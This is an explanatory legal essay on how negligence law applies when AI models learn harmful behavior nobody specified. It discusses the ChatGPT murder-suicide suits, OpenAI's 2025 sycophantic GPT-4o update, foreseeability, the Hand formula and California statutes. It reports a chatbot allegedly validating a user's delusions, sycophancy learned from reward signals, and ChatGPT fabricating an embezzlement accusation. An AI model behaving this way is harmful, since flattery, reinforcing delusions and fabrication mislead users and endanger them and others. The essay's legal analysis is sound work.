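# Proving fault when an AI system learned a harmful behavior that nobody specified

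## How models learn behavior nobody wrote, and what negligence requires

Negligence is the branch of civil law that makes people and companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A negligence claim therefore requires a careless act or omission by somebody. This requirement is hard to apply to modern AI models because engineers do not write most of what a model does. They choose data, scoring rules and tests, and an automatic procedure then adjusts a vast number of values inside the model until its output scores well. Learned behavior is anything a model does because of this training that no person wrote as an instruction or rule. When learned behavior injures someone, the injured person (the claimant) must find a human decision that led to it and show that the decision was careless.

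One pending dispute shows the difficulty. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut, and then himself. Her heirs are suing OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its business partner Microsoft, according to Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) of the Associated Press. The administrator of Soelberg's own estate has brought a separate suit in federal court. She alleges, though no court has found, that over several months ChatGPT's replies confirmed his belief that his family was spying on him and eventually convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

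In February 2026 a judge coordinated the Adams suit with eleven other suits against OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In August another judge was still deciding which lawyers would lead for the claimants, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). At the start of December the families still did not know whether the law could hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026).

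If the allegations are true, deciding who was careless requires knowing how a company makes a model and which parts of that process people control.

### How a model is made

The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. A very small example is y = 3x + 1. In traditional programming, a person picks the 3 and the 1. Suppose the software in a hospital pump delivers ten times the proper dose because a programmer misplaced a decimal point. The claimant's expert can find the line, correct it, run the pump again and confirm that the fault is gone. The company's files will usually show who wrote and reviewed the line. Both sides know which act is at issue, though they can still dispute whether it was careless, since competent programmers make errors too.

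ChatGPT runs on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that its makers first train on very broad data. It too is a function, but it can have billions of constants, called weights, and nobody picks them. An expert who searched the weights for a rule about agreeing with paranoid users would find only numbers.

Training begins with pre-training. The company gathers text, much of it from the internet and some of it now generated by other models. It obtains computing power and chooses an architecture, the high-level structure that organizes the weights. The weights start out more or less random. A learning algorithm feeds the model a fragment such as "The cat sat on a", compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights so that the next prediction will be slightly better. After enough repetitions the model predicts text well, though Ramakrishnan notes that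 it can do nothing else at this point. People chose the text, the architecture and the goal of predicting the next word, but the model learned grammar, facts and conversational manners from the data without anyone approving each one.

Further training turns this predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, annotators write or select examples of good answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely. The annotators do not control how the model will answer a question unlike any in the examples, such as one from a man who thinks his mother is plotting against him.

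Reinforcement learning is even further removed from written instruction. The model produces answers to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. People choose what to reward and how heavily, but the model may learn to score well in ways they never considered. In a common variant called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scorer is also trained. Annotators judge sample answers, and a separate reward model learns to reproduce their judgments and then scores the main model's answers.

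OpenAI has published a fairly full account of this process going wrong. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing the update on April 28. The episode was too short to account for months of conversation between Soelberg and ChatGPT, and nothing in OpenAI's account connects it with the deaths. The episode is useful here because the company itself described both what its staff had decided and what the training had produced.

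The staff had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please and agree with the user. The model learned this behavior even though the company's published guidelines for its models discourage it. OpenAI had no pre-release test that tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company decided to release it. OpenAI later called that decision "the wrong call".

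A claimant could attack several of the decisions described in that account, but might struggle to prove which one produced the behavior. Even OpenAI, which had the best access to the records, could not say firmly. It offered its explanation as an early assessment and wrote only that the changes "may have played a part".

A chatbot's system prompt does resemble ordinary code. It is a set of standing instructions, in plain language, that the company running the chatbot gives the model to govern its conversations. If a system prompt told a companion chatbot never to contradict its user, a claimant could point to that instruction and ask who wrote it. But how closely the model follows the instruction is learned. OpenAI's first remedy in April 2025 was to change the system prompt, late on a Sunday night, to reduce the damage quickly, but it still began restoring the earlier version of the model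 the next day.

The last steps are release and monitoring. Most leading developers keep the model's weights private and offer access through a website or a programming interface. Ramakrishnan points out that these developers can watch for suspicious patterns of use, restrict some features to users of a certain age, and cut off access. A developer that publishes the weights for anyone to download gives up most of that control. The developer of a hosted model therefore keeps making decisions after release, because it can see problems emerging and has to decide how soon to act. OpenAI watched early use of the April update for two days before it intervened.

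The claimants' own case also involves both written and learned behavior. In the petition before the San Francisco Superior Court, lawyers for seven of the coordinated claimants blamed a persistent memory for personal details, mannerisms that convey human-like empathy, heightened sycophancy and round-the-clock availability. Engineers build a memory feature by writing software, and a company explicitly decides to keep a service running all night, so the claimants can expect to find records of those decisions. Sycophancy is harder, because the relevant decisions may concern reward signals and tests, and the people who made them may never have discussed delusional users.

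### Developer, fine-tuner and deployer

More than one company may make these choices. The developer is the company that trains the original model and decides to release it. A fine-tuner is anyone who trains an existing model further on new data for its own purpose. The deployer is the organization that uses the model with customers, staff or the public. If a software firm trains a developer's model further on transcripts of counseling sessions and licenses the result to a university, which offers it to students, the firm is the fine-tuner and the university is the deployer. If the university only writes a system prompt, it remains a deployer, because it has not changed the weights.

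One company can fill several roles. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs the service, so it is both developer and deployer in the Adams case. A fine-tuner does not need to hold the original weights, because developers of hosted models let other firms train derivative copies through an API. The developers can later revoke access to those copies.

### What the claimant must prove

Negligence law varies somewhat among American states, but lawyers usually divide the claim into the same parts: duty, breach, factual causation, legal causation and damage. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) describes how each would apply to AI. The claimant must prove that each part is more likely true than not. The claimant has both a burden of production, which is the duty to offer enough evidence for a jury to be allowed to decide the point, and a burden of persuasion, which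 is the duty to convince. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the claimant loses, so a developer can win without proving anything about its own care.

**Duty.** The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty to take care. Courts now tend to define this broadly, as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, and most defendants do not contest it. One exception is that people generally have no duty to prevent a third party from doing harm, which is relevant to the Adams case because Adams's son killed her. But Choi notes that this exception does not protect a defendant who actively increased the danger, and the claimants' allegation that ChatGPT reinforced the delusion would fit that description.

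To prove **breach**, the claimant must show that the defendant took less care than a reasonably prudent person in the same line of work would have taken. Good intentions do not excuse a lack of care. For a model, this means examining how people designed, tested, released and maintained it. A harmful reply is evidence about those activities but is not itself the breach.

**Factual causation.** The claimant must show that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Choi suggests that in many cases the mere use of an AI system will establish this, as when a fully autonomous car drives into a highway barrier. That seems insufficient for a negligence claim, because the crash shows that the car's driving caused the damage, but the claimant must connect the damage to a person's carelessness. Choi acknowledges that the problem is harder when the developer argues that extra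 safety measures would not have prevented the injury. In the Adams case, a careless choice must have led to the replies, and the replies must have led Soelberg to kill.

The second link can differ even between two people who died in the same house. Richard Seeborg, the federal judge who let the Soelberg estate's suit proceed alongside the state case, observed that whether the model caused Adams's death by encouraging harm to others is a separate question from whether it caused her son's death by encouraging self-harm. He made a similar point about the failure-to-warn claims, Courthouse News reported. Those claims depend on what the defendants knew or had constructive knowledge of, meaning what the law treats them as knowing because reasonable inquiry would have revealed it, and a company might have known of one risk but not the other.

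**Legal causation**, also called proximate cause, means that a court will not hold a defendant liable for a result too remote from its conduct. The usual test is foreseeability, or whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected harm of this general kind. An intervening act by someone else can break the chain of causation, so OpenAI could argue that Soelberg's own violence did so. Blaming the model would be a weaker argument. Choi finds little force in the claim that an AI system is an intervening actor, because the developer still released a volatile system without proper controls. However, lawyers dispute how far a developer can be careless about behavior it could not predict.

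**Damage.** A negligence claim fails if the carelessness caused no harm. A driver who runs a red light and hits no one may get a ticket but owes no compensation. Death, bodily injury and property damage clearly count as harm. Courts are much more reluctant to compensate emotional distress or financial loss on its own, which matters for chatbots because they mostly produce words. Ramakrishnan argues that if a negligently made AI sales agent defrauds a customer, existing negligence law may leave the customer with no remedy against anyone.

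### Why the fault must be human

A human employee who persuaded a disturbed man that his mother was plotting to kill him might well be personally at fault, and the employer would then share liability for negligence on the job. A claimant cannot establish a company's liability for its chatbot this way, because a model is not a legal person and so cannot owe or breach a duty. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study a special legal status for robots (Kim, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*). AI and robotics experts objected, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that legal personality was unnecessary, since harm from AI systems nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. California, where the ChatGPT cases are pending, has gone further and passed a statute that bars defendants from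 using an AI system's autonomy as a defense.

Kim argues that human control over AI spreads among many people rather than disappearing, and that lawyers should speak of harm that AI mediates rather than harm that AI causes. Part of the argument is technical: a model in training cannot depart from the mathematical objective that people set for it. That is true, but training that follows the objective can still produce behavior nobody intended, as OpenAI found with its April 2025 update. Kim's point does help the claimant see where to look for fault, which is among the people who chose the objective and the people who checked the result.

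The claimant need not prove that the company's employees meant any harm, or sue an engineer by name, since the company is liable for its employees' carelessness at work. But the claimant must identify what the company did carelessly, because showing that the model did something terrible is not enough. For example, the claimant might allege that the company rewarded user approval and never tested for sycophancy, when a reasonable company would have tested.

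Strict liability would remove that step, because it does not require proof that the defendant was careless. Its most familiar form is product liability, in which the claimant must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the law entitles people to expect. The claimant must still prove causation and damage. In principle, the court examines the condition of the product instead of the conduct of the people who made the model. This difference is smaller in practice, because American courts have brought ideas of reasonableness back into much of product liability, as Choi observes.

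The Adams and Soelberg estates have pleaded both strict liability and negligence over the same design and the same missing warnings. They have good reason to keep the negligence claims, because no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. If the strict liability claims fail because a court treats the software as a service, the estates will need to prove a careless decision.

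## Whether a developer can be careless about behavior it could not predict

A claimant who has to prove a careless decision can expect the developer to reply that nobody at the company could have known the model would behave as it did. The developer may mean that the harm was unforeseeable. Or it may mean that it knew something could go wrong but had no way to prevent it, and that a court therefore cannot name anything the developer should have done differently.

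### The argument that negligence fails

Karnow (1996), in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, raised the worry about foreseeability long before ChatGPT. He imagined networks full of "intelligent agents", programs that people would send to other computers to carry out tasks autonomously. Because these programs would change as they worked and encounter other programs and unfamiliar data, their owners could not fully predict the results. Microsoft Word's macros, a feature for saving repetitive commands, had already provided a small example by letting hidden programs spread between computers inside ordinary documents. Karnow expected some agents' decisions to be "pathological", meaning destructive as well as surprising, and concluded that existing legal doctrine could not settle who was liable for the resulting injuries.

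Karnow (2013), in *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence*, treated foreseeability as central to tort liability and suggested that negligence and strict liability were both probably insufficient for autonomous robots. Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, expected courts to struggle with foreseeability when people sued AI companies for negligent development. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, finds the same reasoning in the work of many other legal scholars. One of them, Yavar Bathaee, asks how the law can expect a reasonable person to foresee what a system will do if the people who built it cannot.

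Karnow's own description of the injuries as "unintended but inevitable" reveals a weakness in this argument. A developer who knows that some harm is inevitable can foresee harm, even if it cannot predict which decision will cause it or who will be hurt.

In earlier work, Abungu reports, Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specializes in AI governance, urged courts to hold developers liable if they should have anticipated the general risk. His July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, makes a different argument, which concerns breach and does not depend on foreseeability. Weil says that a court deciding a negligence claim asks whether the defendant should have taken some further precaution while carrying on its activity, not whether it should have carried on the activity at all. But some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", in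 words that Ramakrishnan quotes. In those cases, Weil argues, there is "no reasonable precaution that a court can say should have been taken".

Suppose a developer runs every known test for sycophancy, finds nothing wrong and releases the model. After months of conversation with one user, the model starts to endorse his delusions, and experts for both sides agree that no existing test would have revealed this. If Weil is right, the claimant cannot point to a careless act. Weil would therefore apply strict liability. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* explains that strict liability already covers activities, such as blasting, that stay dangerous even when people do them carefully. Many tort scholars would apply strict liability to every kind of AI harm, a trend that *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) criticizes.

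### What a developer has to foresee

Whether harm was foreseeable depends heavily on how precisely someone describes it. In the Adams case, the claimants could describe the danger as a chatbot reinforcing a user's delusions until the user hurts somebody. OpenAI could describe it as a man killing his 83-year-old mother after months of conversation about a family conspiracy. A reasonable developer might well have expected the general danger, but nobody would have predicted the particular events. Abungu expects claimants to choose general descriptions and developers to choose specific ones. American courts consider foreseeability when they decide duty, breach and legal causation, and they do not require the same precision for all three.

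At the breach stage, the claimant can describe the foreseeable injury in fairly general terms, because the exact injury does not matter. The jury considers how likely an injury would have seemed to a reasonable person in the defendant's position, how severe it might have been, and what precautions were available. Abungu repeats an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox, while the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because both exposed other people to the same range of dangers. Similarly, a developer that carelessly omits a test for sycophancy is no less careless if the model merely flatters someone's bad business plan.

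The jury must, however, judge a developer by what the developer knew or should have known at the time. Sycophancy became notorious in 2025, but that does not prove a developer should have worried about it in 2022.

Legal causation requires a closer match. The injury must be "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk", as a Connecticut court put it in *Tetro v. Town of Stratford* (1983). A claim can fail if the type of injury was unexpected, the victim was outside the area of foreseeable danger, or the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. A developer could argue under the last rule that the path from training to injury was too strange, but courts have accepted some very strange paths. In one case that Abungu cites, a collision sent a railroad engine around a circular track until it struck a passenger in a second crash. In another, a taxi hit a building and loosened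 a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The courts found both injuries foreseeable. A developer that should have expected its chatbot to harm delusional users would therefore struggle to escape liability by arguing that no one can explain how the weights produced a particular reply.

The judge, not the jury, decides whether the defendant owed a duty, and states disagree about whether that decision should depend on foreseeability. The disagreement goes back to *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railroad guard accidentally caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, and the explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, who was some distance away. New York's highest court, in a majority opinion by Benjamin Cardozo, held that the railroad owed her no duty because the guard could not reasonably have foreseen any danger to her. The dissenting judge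 thought foreseeability belonged under legal causation, where a jury could consider it.

Arizona and Wisconsin have since removed foreseeability from the duty question. Most states have kept it, and many of their courts look closely at the individual injury. In those states, a developer can sometimes end a case before it reaches a jury by persuading the judge that the model's failure was too unusual for anyone to foresee.

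### Easing the test for duty

Abungu wants to stop developers from winning at that early point, but only when the claimant has suffered personal injury and the system is a highly autonomous agent, meaning one that acts with little or no human oversight.

The justification is that developers chose to build unpredictable systems because they perform better, so they should not be able to use that unpredictability as a defense in court. Engineers make a problem manageable by deciding what to leave out of it, and Abungu calls these decisions abstraction choices. For example, the designer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, and ignores where the beans come from. An AI developer could use a decision tree, a model whose steps a person can read, but it usually chooses a large neural network because the network is more accurate. This choice gives up much of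 the developer's ability to explain the output, and using reinforcement learning also gives up control over how the model earns its reward.

This is a good argument about fairness, but it makes the alternatives sound better than they are. Nobody has built anything like ChatGPT out of decision trees. For many products, a developer can choose only between an opaque model and no model. Abungu more or less concedes this by accepting that the risks of abstraction are inseparable from its benefits. If so, choosing an opaque model does not show carelessness unless the developer should have abandoned the product.

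Abungu's proposed change would vary by state. Oregon's courts effectively presume foreseeability when they consider duty, so they would not need to change. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but let policy reasons defeat it, and they would have to limit those reasons to extraordinary situations, such as a threat to national security. The main change would come in states such as New York, where judges look closely at the facts of each injury. They would instead treat it as foreseeable that an autonomous agent may injure someone through misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behavior that conflicts with what people intended).

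In Abungu's example, a hospital uses an agent to schedule surgery. The agent wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. In a state like New York, the developer could argue that the error arose from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, which no reasonable developer would have anticipated. The developer might win without a trial. Under Abungu's proposal, the judge would ask only whether the death falls into the broad category of injuries from misuse, malfunction or misalignment. The claimant would still have to prove breach and legal causation.

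The tort scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object in general to removing foreseeability from duty. They think that making people responsible for preventing injuries they cannot foresee is unreasonably burdensome, and they doubt it would make anyone more careful. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still limit liability at the later stages, and that a broad duty might encourage general precautions, such as using more transparent models. The first reply is convincing, because a developer that owes a duty pays no damages unless it also breached that duty. But the developer would still lose a chance of early dismissal, and defending a case through to trial is expensive even for the winner.

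The proposal might not help the Adams heirs, because a chatbot that only converses with a user may not be autonomous enough to qualify. The proposal also does not answer Weil, because the lack of any useful precaution becomes a problem only after the claimant has established a duty.

### When releasing the model is the careless act

Suppose a developer releases a model knowing that a substantial risk of harmful behavior remains and that it cannot reduce the risk further. Weil treats this as a decision about whether to engage in an activity, which courts supposedly do not examine in negligence cases. Ramakrishnan replies that a court could just as easily find the developer careless in how it developed and released models, and considers this the more natural description.

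The label may not matter, because courts have said that a defendant can be negligent for doing something that nobody can do safely enough. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court described a drug company's duty as a continuum that runs from warning people of dangers, through stronger warnings, to taking the drug off the market or never selling it. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a British case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

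These cases undermine Weil's claim that a court would have nothing to fault, but they also show how difficult such a suit is to win. The Pennsylvania court said that a company should not sell a drug if it knows, or should know, that the drug is "too harmful to be used by anyone". That hardly describes a chatbot that most people use without injury. The cricket club won its case because the chance of a ball hitting someone outside the ground was so small. A developer whose model had seriously harmed a handful of its many users would surely cite that result.

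Judges may also keep this kind of claim away from a jury. Under the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, wider social concerns may justify ruling that a defendant had no duty when a claimant argues that merely manufacturing a product was negligent. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that courts are cautious about such claims. For example, few judges would let a jury find a truck driver negligent for taking a longer but prettier route to the grocery store, even though the extra miles put pedestrians at some additional risk. Ramakrishnan expects judges and jurors to be less indulgent with AI developers, because society accepts ordinary driving but has not accepted the release of systems that might behave dangerously. That prediction seems safest for egregious behavior, such as encouraging a child to commit suicide, and less safe when a model gives a patient a plausible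 diagnosis that turns out to be wrong.

### Putting numbers on the decision

Lawyers often express the test for breach as a formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is the probability of the loss. When a precaution would only reduce the risk, P is the reduction in that probability.

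Suppose a model has a 3% chance of causing $2 billion in harm, and extra testing would cost $20 million and cut the chance to 1%. The testing would reduce the expected harm from $60 million to $20 million. Since that $40 million reduction is twice what the testing costs, a developer that omits the testing is careless. This is true even if the developer cannot predict what the tests will find, as long as it knows they are likely enough to find something serious.

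If, as Weil supposes, no test would reduce the 3% risk, it would not be careless to skip the $20 million of testing. The only precaution left would be not releasing the model, which would prevent the entire $60 million in expected harm. The burden of that precaution is the value of the benefits that the developer and the public would lose. Releasing the model is careless if those benefits are worth $40 million but reasonable if they are worth $500 million, in which case the injured person gets nothing from a negligence claim.

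Weil is right that negligence leaves some victims of unpreventable behavior without compensation, as in the $500 million case. But they go uncompensated because the court has examined the release and found it justified, not because it had nothing to examine. Ramakrishnan sees it as an advantage that courts weigh benefits under negligence law. A model that helps doctors with difficult diagnoses benefits patients in ways that the developer cannot fully charge for. A developer that had to pay for every reasonable suggestion that proved wrong might make the model far less helpful or withdraw it.

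The relevant benefit in this comparison is the difference between releasing the model and taking the next best option, so a developer should not be able to win by listing everything its product is good for. OpenAI already had an earlier version of GPT-4o when it released its sycophantic update, so the benefit of that release was only what the update added.

A developer can also choose an option between full release and none. Ramakrishnan describes staged release, in which a developer gives some groups access before others, and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both restricted access to powerful models. Suppose a limited release would sacrifice $15 million in benefits but reduce the 3% risk to 2%, preventing $20 million in expected harm. The developer should then choose the limited release, even if nobody can say what the model might do wrong. A developer can also limit harm that nobody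 predicted by watching how people use a model and being ready to withdraw it. To benefit from Weil's argument, then, a developer would have to show that it could neither predict the behavior nor do anything worthwhile to contain it.

The same figures show why a claimant who proves carelessness may still fail to prove causation. The extra testing would have removed two of the three percentage points of risk, so if the harm occurs, there is about a two-in-three chance that testing would have prevented it. That meets the requirement that causation be more likely than not. The limited release would have removed only one point, so a claimant with no better evidence probably could not prove that rejecting it caused the injury, even after proving that rejecting it was careless. A claimant who challenges the decision to release the model at all avoids this difficulty, because an unreleased model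 would not have reached the user, but must persuade the court that the whole release was unreasonable.

The parties in a real case will not have agreed figures, and the probability of harm from emergent behavior is especially hard to estimate. If the risk of the $2 billion harm were 0.3% instead of 3%, the expected harm would be $6 million, and even a perfect test would not be worth $20 million. Jurors do not have to do this calculation. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The formula is more useful for helping lawyers identify what they disagree about.

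### What developers plead, and what California forbids

If it were a strong defense to say that dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent, developers could be expected to use it. Ramakrishnan looked for a case in which an AI developer had answered a complaint this way and found none. The developers instead claimed to have been careful. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him to do so, OpenAI answered in November 2025 that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, that the model had passed, and that the company had taken reasonable steps.

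This evidence is useful, but there are few cases, and some have ended early. Character.AI, another chatbot company, and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle five of them. Developers also have tactical reasons to avoid the argument. A company that pleads impossibility tells the jury that it released something it could not control. Ramakrishnan thinks this would invite punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct instead of compensating for a loss. The pleadings therefore show that developers find the argument unattractive, but a court could still accept it. A developer that first claims it tested carefully could also argue at trial that no test would have found the problem.

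The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved that October, rules out one version of the argument. It added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, which bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from asserting as a defense that the "artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The section therefore covers developers, fine-tuners and deployers. It defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment. Both chatbots and self-driving cars would fit this definition.

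Under this rule, OpenAI could not avoid liability by arguing that ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's delusions autonomously. The section does not create a new kind of claim, and the claimant must still prove carelessness. The section also does not address harm that occurred before it became law, as Adams's death did, so the parties might dispute whether it applies to her case.

The California Legislature expressly preserved a defendant's right to present evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Comparative fault allows a court to divide responsibility among the parties by their share of the blame. OpenAI could still point to Soelberg's own conduct, and the developer of a hospital's scheduling agent could still blame the hospital for using it badly. Neither developer could assign part of the blame to the model, at least if courts read this provision together with the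 ban on the autonomy defense.

Defendants may also present evidence on causation and foreseeability. OpenAI could argue that Soelberg would have killed his mother without ChatGPT, or that no reasonable developer would have expected a chatbot to lead a user to violence. A developer may not argue that the model acted by itself, but it may argue that nobody could reasonably have expected the model to act as it did. This is a fine distinction for judges to apply, since the same engineer's testimony about unpredictable training could support both arguments. Weil's argument seems to be permitted, because a developer that says it had no reasonable precaution available is denying that it was careless, which the section allows.

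## How courts decide what reasonable care required

When a developer denies that it was careless, the claimant must show what a careful developer would have done. No court has listed the steps an AI company must take. A jury usually decides what care was required after hearing what other developers do and what experts think developers should do. Sometimes it also considers a statute or the defendant's own policies.

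### The reasonable developer

Inexperience does not excuse a defendant from the standard of the reasonably prudent person. Choi explains that the law requires a newly licensed teenager to drive as carefully as anyone else. It would likewise require an unpaid hobbyist who trains models to know whatever a prudent modeler knows, including common techniques. A prudent modeler need not adopt research that is not yet well established in practice. The standard varies with the job. Someone who trains models might have to match a person with a doctorate in machine learning, while someone who cleans data might have to match only a high school or college graduate.

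In a claim about sycophancy, the parties could argue about whether testing for it was common at the time or still a research topic. Researchers at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, published measurements of sycophancy in several companies' chatbots in 2023. Their work suggests OpenAI could have run such a test by 2025, but the claimant would still want an expert to testify that careful developers did so, or should have.

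Fathom, an AI policy group, thinks it is hard for a juror to decide whether a company chose sensible tests ten years earlier, when the field was new and messy. It also expects AI to change so much before a verdict that the result will teach companies little about how to behave. Jurors already judge surgeons and engineers in hindsight, but those professions have textbooks that show what people knew at the time, and AI developers have much less documentation of this kind.

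### Industry custom

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the leading case on custom, Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs liable for omitting a precaution that most tug owners also omitted. The tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928. Radio broadcasts had warned of a gale, but neither tug had a working receiver, and two barges sank. Only one tug line supplied receivers as a general practice. But receivers were cheap and reliable, and Hand wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

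Industry custom is still useful evidence. A jury may infer that a developer was careless if it skipped a test all its competitors run, or careful if it ran every test they run, but the jury doesn't have to draw either inference.

AI developers may not have customs precise enough for a court to compare with a defendant's conduct. Choi sees some prospect of agreement, because commercial developers are few and use similar methods. But early standards have been vague. The AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency, lists broad principles such as safety and fairness and leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. A claimant would struggle to use it to prove that a developer ran too few tests.

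### Treating developers as professionals

Courts give custom much more weight when they judge doctors and lawyers. A doctor who follows an established practice has taken due care, even if it belongs to a minority school that most doctors reject. Choi suggests that this standard may suit AI better than ordinary reasonableness, because methods are changing quickly and experts disagree about which are safest. The standard would still expose obviously unacceptable practices, and it would make AI experts explain their customs in court.

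The choice of standard could decide a case. If a developer released a chatbot without testing it for sycophancy, and no competitor tested for it either, the developer would probably win under the professional standard, but under *The T.J. Hooper* a jury could find that the whole industry had been careless.

Courts defer to doctors partly because doctors train for years, need a license and owe duties to their patients. AI engineers do not need a license, and their employers set their priorities. *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, by Fordham law professor Chinmayi Sharma, proposes requiring a license to build commercial AI products and having the profession write technical standards and discipline its members. Deference to AI engineers would be easier to justify after such a reform. Without it, deference could let companies that compete to release models quickly lower the standard of care by all skipping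 the same precaution.

Other scholars would hold companies to a higher standard, either the utmost care that innkeepers and common carriers owe their customers or a fiduciary's duty of loyalty to the people whose data the companies hold. Choi doubts that engineers would know what to do differently under either standard.

### Statutes and published safety frameworks

Legislators can set the standard of care by statute. Under negligence per se, a court may treat the violation of a safety statute as proof of carelessness. In California, the violation creates a presumption of carelessness that the defendant can rebut. The presumption applies only if the violation caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent and the injured person was among those it was meant to protect.

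This condition limits claimants' use of California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The statute requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. Only the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations. A catastrophic risk involves the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The family of one person who died after talking to a chatbot would therefore have difficulty claiming the presumption, even if the developer had ignored its framework entirely.

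New York's RAISE Act has the same limitation. The governor signed it in December 2025, lawmakers then amended it to follow California's approach more closely, and it takes effect in January 2027.

A narrower California statute, SB 243, fits chatbot cases better. It requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content, and it allows injured people to sue. But it took effect in January 2026, after Suzanne Adams and her son had died, and the required protocol concerns self-harm, not violence against others.

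A safety framework can help a claimant even when the statute behind it does not. If a company skips a test it promised in writing, the promise shows that it knew of the risk and considered the test worth running. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that jurors could consider a police department's own driving rules as evidence of the care an officer should have taken. But in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), New York's highest court held that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demanded more than reasonable care. A developer sued in New York could therefore argue that its framework demanded more than the law required.

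How much a framework proves also depends on its wording. A claimant can check whether a developer kept a promise to run a named test before every release, but has very little to check if the developer only promised to "consider" a risk.

Two legal bodies have begun to offer guidance, though neither can bind an American court. In January 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued for consultation a draft statement on liability for AI harms. Under the draft, an AI system has no legal personality and cannot itself be liable, and ordinary negligence principles apply to the people and companies involved. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024 under the New York University professor Mark Geistfeld. The project takes the form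 of "principles", which recommend rules to courts and legislatures.

### Withholding a model as a precaution

A developer may argue that no company in a competitive market can be expected to hold back a finished model. Evidence that a competitor had done so would weaken this argument. Suppose a competitor ran alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and found that its finished model often deceived users. It therefore shelved the model and released a better-behaved one two months later.

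The rival's decision would show that a developer can test for such behavior and act on the result, and the short delay would suggest that the burden of doing so was modest. In a claim against another developer, this evidence would resemble the evidence that one towing line supplied its tugs with radios.

A company's decision to withhold a model after testing it would be weaker evidence in a claim against that company over an older model than in a claim against a competitor. Recent tests do not show what the company could have detected a year or more earlier, and the company may have been more careful than the law requires. Courts also generally refuse to treat a defendant's safety improvement after an injury as proof of earlier negligence, because they do not want to discourage improvements. If the company disputed that withholding a model was practicable, the claimant could try to offer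 the evidence for that purpose only.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

A claimant who never explains what the developer should have done can lose without a trial, as a Georgia case shows. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C.* (2025), a law firm's summary, the journalist Frederick Riehl was researching a gun-rights foundation's lawsuit against Washington State's attorney general. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarized them accurately, and then entered a link to the document. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open links, but after repeated attempts it produced a summary in which the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl discovered within about an hour and a half that the accusation was made up, and he never published it.

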